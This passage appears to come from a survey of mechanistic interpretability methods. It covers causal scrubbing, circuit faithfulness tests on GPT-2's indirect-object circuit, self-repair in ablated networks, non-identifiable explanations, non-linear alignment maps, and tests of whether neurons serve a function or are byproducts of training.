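In another small model, researchers studied induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", such a head would favour "ley". The researchers first tested a simple account of how these heads get their information, and it recovered only 35% of performance. They then revised the account to let the heads compare three tokens at a time, added other routes for information and gave three earlier heads special treatment, which raised the figure to 86%. Because they made these changes after seeing the first account fail, the 86% is weaker evidence than the same score for an explanation fixed in advance.

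A hypothesis can score perfectly and still contain errors. If the subject is the first noun in every test sentence, scrubbing cannot distinguish a subject detector from a first-noun detector. A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves out components that hinder the task, such as the negative name movers. Replacing their outputs with random ones may improve performance and offset losses elsewhere.

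Causal scrubbing permits only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, so any loss of performance counts against the hypothesis as stated. Redwood Research admits that this is inconsistent with its practice of accepting explanations that fall short of 100%. Without a threshold chosen beforehand, it is unclear whether 72% is a pass.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later said the project's main contribution was negative results. He wrote that causal scrubbing had given "mediocre results" on the indirect-object task, and that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. A commenter replied that an explanation of modular addition in a toy network had held up quite well under scrubbing.

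### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average logit difference after they mean-ablated every head outside circuit C.

To be faithful, a circuit must have a logit difference close to the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. The odds favouring the right name fell from about 35:1 in the model to about 22:1 in the circuit.

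A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts the model uses. Imagine a network with two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the researcher removes the same heads K from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

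With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gap was small. But when they searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it had passed the random tests.

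Minimality requires every head to matter in some situation, possibly only after other heads are removed. All 26 heads met this condition, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The smaller circuit was therefore the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone, but random removals exposed its gaps much more easily than those of the full circuit.

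### Six circuits put to the test

Researchers still have to decide how faithful a circuit must be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The independence test checks whether the model's performance after the circuit is removed is unrelated to its original performance. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing connections that the researchers added at random.

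They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into networks deliberately and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Reverse a sequence; work out how often a token occurs | Both passed | Both passed | Both passed |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
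| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a description of a Python function | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Choose "Mary" over "John" | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Give a later year for the end of an event | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every sentence fails the equivalence test, but one with large errors can pass if the errors go in both directions equally often. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real discrepancy.

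The two verdicts on whether the indirect-object circuit is minimal are compatible because they answer different questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether each head matters in some situation, whereas Shi and colleagues asked whether each connection matters in the circuit as it stands. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit.

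The discovered circuits were still much better than arbitrary parts of the network. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that included 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model.

These tests, like McCann's thresholds, don't check the labels given to the parts. They can refute a claim about which connections produce the behaviour, but testing a claim about what those connections compute requires something like the name-copying test or an interchange intervention.

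### When the rest of the network compensates

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads that had contributed little before now pushed the output strongly towards the right name. They called eight of these backup name mover heads. Someone relying on ablation alone could have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

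In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation could also disrupt later layers.

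The reason was that later layers had changed what they did. When one attention layer was removed, another often contributed more. Some feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the preferred answer's logit, and they now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 10 units may lower the logit by only 3. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) as showing that the amount of compensation varies between inputs.

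An ablation that leaves the output unchanged refutes the claim that the network needs the component, but not the claim that the component normally contributes, because other components may have compensated for its loss. To test for compensation by later components, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding those components at their original values. If the output still doesn't change, compensation by those components cannot explain the result.

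The claim that backup heads exist to replace damaged ones is a claim about their origin. Wang and colleagues suggested that they were produced by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model compensated for damage although it was trained without dropout. Their result shows that a network can learn to compensate without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that can cope.

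### A change that wakes a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer, hoping to find where the network stores one piece of information. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output even when the network doesn't normally use the information in that direction.

Suppose the activations differ between singular and plural subjects by an amount D along direction u, but later layers ignore u. Later layers do respond to another direction w, at right angles to u, but the activations never vary along w. Neither direction helps the network choose a verb. Now let the researcher patch along the direction halfway between them:

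v = (u + w)/√2

The two inputs differ by D/√2 along v, so the patch adds

(D/√2) · v = (D/2) · (u + w)

Patching along v moves the activation by D/2 along w, and later layers respond. The network may switch from "is" to "are" as if it used v to determine the subject's number, even though the patch itself created the connection between number and output. Patching along u or w alone would have no effect, because later layers don't respond to u and the activations don't differ along w.

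Makelov and colleagues reported examples of this problem in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. The reply by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, concerns how common the problem is and how to recognise it. The calculation shows that the problem can occur, so a change in the output is not enough to show that the network normally uses the patched direction. A useful check is to split v into the part that later layers read and the part they do not read, then patch each part alone. If neither part has an effect alone, the original result needs another explanation.

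### Scores that depend on the test

Interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Resampling gives each component a value it normally takes, but two components that normally agree may receive values from different sentences. Redwood Research points out that this can improve performance if the usual correlation between the components is harmful. This could make a bad explanation look better than it is.

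Shi and colleagues tested the indirect-object and greater-than circuits by replacing activations with those from a similar sentence with different key words. Replacing the entire model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. One possible reason is that a complete replacement amounts to running the model normally on the other sentence, whereas a partial one mixes activations from two sentences. The anomaly disappeared when they used zero ablation instead.

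Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found more generally that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to apparently minor choices about ablation. A score such as 87% therefore applies to a circuit only under the ablation procedure used. A researcher who tries several procedures and reports only the best score makes the claim harder to refute.

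The behaviour to be explained can also depend on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on the task as 79.7%. Different scoring rules could account for much of the gap. In the earlier study, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so the right name can be more probable than the wrong one without being the most probable next word.

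### Putting bounds on the results

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* deals with a narrower problem. Researchers usually test a few thousand inputs and report an average, which could differ from the true average by chance. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

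A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 tests, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at test n. These amounts add up to δ, so the researcher can stop at any time. The resulting margin is wider, about 0.07 after 2,000 tests.

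In a more efficient method, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. The researcher rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the gambler's money by 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the value is correct. The margin of error shrinks quickly if the scores vary little, and it was about 0.005 after 2,000 tests of the indirect-object circuits.

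Asiaee applied both methods to circuits of different sizes for the indirect-object task. Each test copied a circuit's activations from a clean run into a corrupted run and measured the recovery.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to establish at least 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests to establish at least 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 |
| 7 | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 |
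| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

In 2026, part of the older circuit passed a well-controlled test, even though the whole circuit had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The results are compatible because Asiaee tested whether restoring a few heads brings back most of the preference for the right name, while Shi and colleagues tested whether the circuit alone matches the model and whether anything relevant remains without it. All five sets of heads passed Asiaee's test, so a pass doesn't identify which of them is the circuit. Asiaee says the method gives reliable estimates of a chosen score but cannot establish that the score captures the right causal structure.

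### Causal relevance and causal role

The three heads in the smallest of these circuits are name movers. They act after earlier heads have identified the repeated name, so copying the name movers' clean activations largely copies the finished answer. A recovery of 96% shows that these heads are causally relevant, but it provides little evidence about how the network selects the name.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between causal relevance and causal role with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region in a finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing. If the region produced the song, destroying it permanently should be at least as harmful, yet birds with permanent damage recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region. Someone who saw only the temporary effect could mistake this disruption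 for the loss of the region's own function.

Ablating a component of a trained network resembles the sudden silencing, since the network's weights are not adjusted to compensate. A large fall in performance may therefore show only that later layers don't work properly with the altered input. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities an intervention should change, how it should change them, and which it should leave alone. The experiments on position and name in the S-inhibition heads came close to this standard, because rival accounts of the heads' role predicted different results.

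Wang and colleagues also used their account of the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model suppresses whichever name appears twice, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part in which John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. When the inserted sentence named John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

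The prediction concerned the heads' supposed function, and it could have failed. But Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit. They also observed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that their analysis of the original sentences didn't cover.

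## When rival explanations pass the same tests

Five different sets of attention heads passed Asiaee's test of the indirect-object circuit, so the test does not rule out any of them, even though at most one can be the circuit.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have fixed. When several explanations meet them, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between those explanations, as with the heads that track the subject or the first noun.

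### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input X of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between four candidates for the circuit: A alone, B alone, both nodes, or neither. A standard faithfulness test sets every node outside the candidate to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same, as in the first row below. In the other rows, the researcher sets one node of the full network, and each candidate predicts the output. A candidate that omits a node fixes that node at 0, so it predicts that setting the node won't change the output.

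| Intervention | Network's output | A alone | B alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |

Three of the four candidates get a perfect score on the standard test. If we prefer the smallest circuit, A alone and B alone still tie. The two nodes are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

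Setting the nodes by hand distinguishes the rival circuits. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit with only B predicts that the output will still follow X, which is wrong when X is 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches every row, and the rule of choosing the smallest circuit would have discarded it.

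### Explanations as answers to declared questions

*Dead Salmons* generalises from this example by treating an explanation as a simplified model that stands in for the network when someone asks certain questions about it. The researcher has to declare which questions count and how often each comes up, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then its average over the questions q:

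L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here μ(q) is the share of the time question q comes up, and D is the size of the mistake. If the five questions in the table are equally common and X is 1 half the time, the error is 0 for both nodes together, 0.2 for either node alone and 0.7 for neither. An explanation is identifiable if no other allowed explanation has an error as low, except ones that differ from it only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore.

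Many existing scores fit this scheme. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are all the possible swaps, weighted equally, and each answer counts as either right or wrong.

If at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out other explanations but cannot make more of them pass, because an explanation that answers a list of questions correctly also answers any part of that list correctly. So removing questions cannot make an explanation unique if it wasn't already.

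When every explanation makes some mistakes, adding questions is still worthwhile, but the explanation with the fewest errors so far isn't guaranteed to stay ahead. Suppose one explanation gets 1% of the old questions wrong and its rival 2%, but on an equal number of new questions they get 10% and 3% wrong. Across all the questions, the first then has an error rate of 5.5% and the rival 2.5%.

A researcher can also reduce the number of explanations that pass by allowing fewer candidates. This helps when the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit by chance. It does not help when the network really has two sufficient pathways, and that case requires more interventions. A researcher who considers only three candidates and finds that one fits has assumed that the true explanation is among them. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting that restriction as an assumption.

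### Counting the explanations of small networks

The two-pathway network was designed to be ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces the same ambiguity, using networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

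They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activations. They found 45,543 such labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The second search started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for units that held its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

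Two rival labellings fit the same circuit in another of their XOR networks. Two units feed the circuit's output. Under both labellings, the first unit is on when the inputs are equal and the second is on when they differ. One labelling treats the output as the opposite of the first unit, and the other treats it as a copy of the second. Both fit on ordinary inputs because the two units are always opposites there. Setting one of the units by hand would show whether the output follows it, as with A and B.

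Interventions did not remove all the ambiguity, though. In the same network, two units each perfectly matched the value "at least one input is on". Some of the other disagreements are less serious. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect matches in this network, but two of those differ only in that one uses "both inputs are on" where the other uses its opposite, "not both". The four formulas therefore represent fewer than four distinct algorithms.

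When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. They excluded the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true number of labelled circuits is higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

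Larger models differ from these networks in ways that could reduce the number of rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations for each operation fell, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units. But the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. They concede that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

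### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher must say which activations hold a variable. Information about the variable may be spread over many units, so researchers often change coordinates first, usually by rotating the activations. If h is a layer's activations and φ is an invertible map into the new coordinates, the researcher computes φ(h) for two inputs, replaces some entries of the first with the corresponding entries of the second, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

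In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ need not be a rotation or even linear, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, given some fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.

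Roughly, the first condition lets φ identify the input from its activations and encode whatever value the algorithm needs. The second lets φ⁻¹ produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, regardless of what the network computes.

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that do not. They used the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm for it, which checks the order in which the names appear and then chooses one of them. With a flexible φ, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

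A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, yet the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the first. Passing the test with such a map is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps for this reason but cannot justify the preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of it.

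Two results from Sutter and colleagues make the problem less severe. First, a different algorithm, for a task about whether objects are the same, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, so training does not always find the φ that must exist according to the theorem. Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have succeeded. Second, a flexible map trained on the indirect-object task scored poorly when all the names in the test sentences were new. Adding new names to the test revealed a flaw in the match that the original questions could not.

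Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that what a network computes is relative to the class of maps allowed, and want researchers to choose that class to suit the explanation's purpose. They stress generalisation and prediction, which fits the failure on new names.

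Geiger and colleagues also give some reason to start with linear maps. In a network trained on the task about sameness, no grouping of individual units matched the expected algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable in non-linear form. This evidence is limited because most of the research they cite looked only for linear forms.

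Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs do not agree in gender. The paper adds that the real variable may still be present, in a form the map cannot find. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under every corresponding intervention does not establish where in the network a variable is. Such agreement is therefore not enough to support a claim like "this head holds the number of the subject".

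### How do networks multiply permutations?

In one case, researchers also proposed rival explanations of networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, and then revised those explanations. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as doing b and then a. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements, together with this way of combining them, a group.

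In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks use matrices. A group representation assigns each rearrangement a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. In the simplest representation, this score is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, so it is highest when c is the right answer.

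*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives a different explanation of networks trained on the same problem. It finds that hidden units sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized sets based on a shared feature, such as where the fifth object ends up. Suppose a unit has to detect whether ab, meaning b followed by a, moves object 5 to position 3. This happens exactly when b moves object 5 to the position whose contents a then moves to position 3. If each position has its own number, the unit can add the number for the position where b puts object 5 and subtract the number for the position from which a fills position 3. The total is zero exactly when the two positions are the same. Enough units of this kind can determine the answer without multiplying any matrices.

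Both accounts predict a good fit between a network's activity and group representations, so finding one does not favour either account. The coset account predicts this fit because any quantity that depends only on a coset can also be written as a combination of entries from certain representation matrices. The evidence against the matrix account came from the hidden units, which had a coset structure that account had not predicted.

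In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues described further structure in these networks and moved towards combining the coset account with its rival. They found that the networks approximately respect the symmetry of the problem in each input, which means that combining an input with a fixed rearrangement shifts the scores of the possible answers in roughly the corresponding way.

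They also used a demanding test, based on proving a network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements establishes the accuracy, but an explanation that captures how the network works should allow a shorter proof that the accuracy is at least a certain level. Their explanation gave a proof about three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This shows that those explanations left out something the proof needed, not that everything in them was false. The new explanation may also be incomplete, since it gave no such guarantee for more than half of the networks.

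### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition provides another pair of explanations. On each of the circles that networks use for this task, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. Neel Nanda and colleagues had proposed that a network adds two numbers by adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. It can do this by multiplying coordinates:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

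The score for a possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right sum.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks appear to add the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum of the points is

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives a direction that depends only on a + b, so the network can still find the answer. But the first factor depends on the distance between a and b, and the score becomes

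|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, every score is close to zero. For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, the first factor is about 0.03 for a = 1 and b = 30. A second circle with k = 2 solves the problem because the factor there is almost 1.

The clock and pizza methods both give correct sums, so testing accuracy cannot distinguish them. But only the pizza method would make the network's score for the right answer depend strongly on a − b, the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network that they made to attend equally to both numbers, but not in one with ordinary attention. The claim that every such network uses the clock method was therefore false, although some may use it.

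Researchers have since disputed how fundamental the difference is. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these networks all use the same, more abstract algorithm, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers and several circles together leave only one. The same year, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that networks with fixed and learned attention arrange the numbers in equivalent shapes, and so do not use different algorithms.

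Whether the clock and the pizza are rivals therefore depends on how much detail an explanation includes. The claim that the network combines information from several circles is compatible with both, but evidence that particular units only add would refute the more specific claim that those units multiply cosines.

### What to do with the survivors

*Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that the tests have not ruled out. In the two-pathway example, a researcher who has run only the standard test should say that the circuit contains A, B or both. That claim is modest but could still be false, and it is more informative than naming A just because the search found A first.

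A full list of 45,543 labelled circuits would be useless to a reader, and nobody can produce a full list for large networks. It is more practical to report what the explanations known to pass the tests have in common. If they all include an attention head that passes on whether the subject is singular or plural, but differ on which head it is, a researcher can report that some head does this and leave open which one. That claim may not hold if someone finds another explanation that passes.

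Another response is to choose by explanatory virtues, the qualities scientists value besides fit with the data, such as simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use such virtues to evaluate interpretability methods in a companion paper. They also hold that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation, so the choice has a right answer. *Dead Salmons* replies that even if there is one true explanation, researchers need evidence that singles it out.

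Preferring the simpler explanation in the two-pathway example excluded the only circuit that survived the interventions. Training does not generally discourage redundancy, and the backup heads described earlier show that language models contain plenty of it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. Simplicity seems more useful for deciding what to test first. Unification was a better criterion in the group multiplication case, but the new explanation there was also preferable because it supported a proof that the older ones could not.

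A pragmatist would judge explanations by how useful they are and might accept several. Méloux and colleagues read the dispute over activation patching this way. Makelov and colleagues wanted an explanation to represent how the network normally works, while part of the reply to them was that the explanation they criticised still let people predict and control the network. Both sides can be right because they wanted different things from an explanation.

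But the use of an explanation also determines which questions it must answer. "A alone" is enough for someone who only wants to predict the two-pathway network's output, and it will never mislead them. If they rely on it to stop the network from outputting 1, however, and disable A, the output will still follow X.

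## Telling a function from a byproduct

A component may have no function, or may no longer serve the one it had. Calling it a byproduct is too vague to test, because training can produce functionless structures in several ways, and each requires different evidence.

### Five ways to have no function

Suppose a head attends from verbs to their subjects, and a researcher claims that the function of this attention is to choose the verb form. The table lists five other explanations.

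| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of the architecture or the training method | Changing that part of the design removes the pattern, and verb choice does not suffer | The pattern survives the change |
| Inherited from the input | Random networks show the pattern just as strongly | The trained network shows it much more strongly |
| Encoded but unused | Erasing the information affects verb choice no more than erasing random directions | Erasing it disrupts verb choice in particular |
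| Vestige | Removing the head does damage at an early checkpoint but not at the end | The head never mattered, or still does |
| Scaffold | Removing the head at the end is harmless, but preventing it from forming spoils training | Training succeeds without it |

Several of these can be true at once. Information inherited from the input may also go unused, and a scaffold that remains in the finished network is also a vestige. Saphra's essay in The Gradient mentions a related case, in which one structure can develop only after another, as a complex eye requires light sensing first. Unlike a scaffold, light sensing is still useful once the eye exists.

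Researchers can test for inherited or unused information with a finished network and some random networks. They need checkpoints from training to identify a vestige, and they usually have to train new networks to identify side effects and scaffolds.

### Neurons that prefer one class

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this by comparing a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ₁, with its average for all other classes, μ₂:

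selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A neuron whose activation averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. If selectivity makes neurons useful, removing the most selective ones should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues found almost no such relation in a network that reads handwritten digits (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on small colour photographs, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (−0.428).

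Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, report the training experiment mentioned earlier, in which they penalised selectivity by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training discourages it. If accuracy then fell, that would suggest that networks need selectivity. A rise would suggest that selectivity holds them back, and no change would suggest that it is irrelevant.

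In an 18-layer network trained without a penalty on selectivity, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. With the penalty at α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Even stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In another network, reducing selectivity twentyfold changed accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested.

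The penalty applied to single neurons, so training could have satisfied it by moving selectivity into combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, training may have moved some of the selectivity into combinations instead of removing it.

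In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks develop this selectivity if they can do without most of it. They studied the training of a 50-layer network. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. The team then applied the penalty at different points in training.

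| Penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak (α = −1), from the start | About the same as without a penalty |
| Strong (α = −20), from the start | Much worse |
| Strong, starting after one to five epochs | Nearly the same as without a penalty |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are vestiges of a period in training when the network needed them. The evidence that these neurons used to matter more is mixed. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage at early checkpoints than at later ones, but this trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. At every checkpoint, removing neurons at random did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

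The timing of the penalty is better evidence that selectivity is a scaffold, because a finished network can do well with little selectivity in these layers, but training suffered when the penalty suppressed it from the start. However, a strong penalty may disrupt a barely trained network whatever it penalises. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network much worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but we'd expect the same result if any strong extra term did harm at that stage. Penalising some irrelevant property equally strongly during the same epoch would help to separate the two explanations.

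When the team switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs. Early selectivity therefore seems useful but not indispensable, unless the network formed its scaffold late.

### Information that a network does not use

In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues tested whether models encode information that their task doesn't require. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the models' activations well above chance. The models inherited much of this information from the word vectors they started with. In artificial tasks, models even encoded properties that varied at random and were unrelated to the right answer.

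In the same year, Elazar and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether a model uses such information, which they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to find the direction w that best predicted a property, then erased that direction from each activation x. If w has length one, the result is

x′ = x − (w · x) w

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. Then they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In BERT, how easily a probe could detect a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt word prediction.

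If erasing a property has no effect, the model does not use it in linear form at that layer, though it could still use a nonlinear version. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the erased directions may also carry other information. For instance, most subjects are nouns, so erasing grammatical roles would probably remove some information about parts of speech.

One way to reduce this ambiguity is to predict which outputs an ablation should make worse. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) does this for words with more than one meaning, such as "match" and "light". Some neurons respond differently to a word's two senses, while "sense-blind" neurons do not. For 53 words in GPT-2, mean-ablating the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the text) by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences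 that used the other. Ablating an equal number of sense-blind neurons had little effect on either set of sentences.

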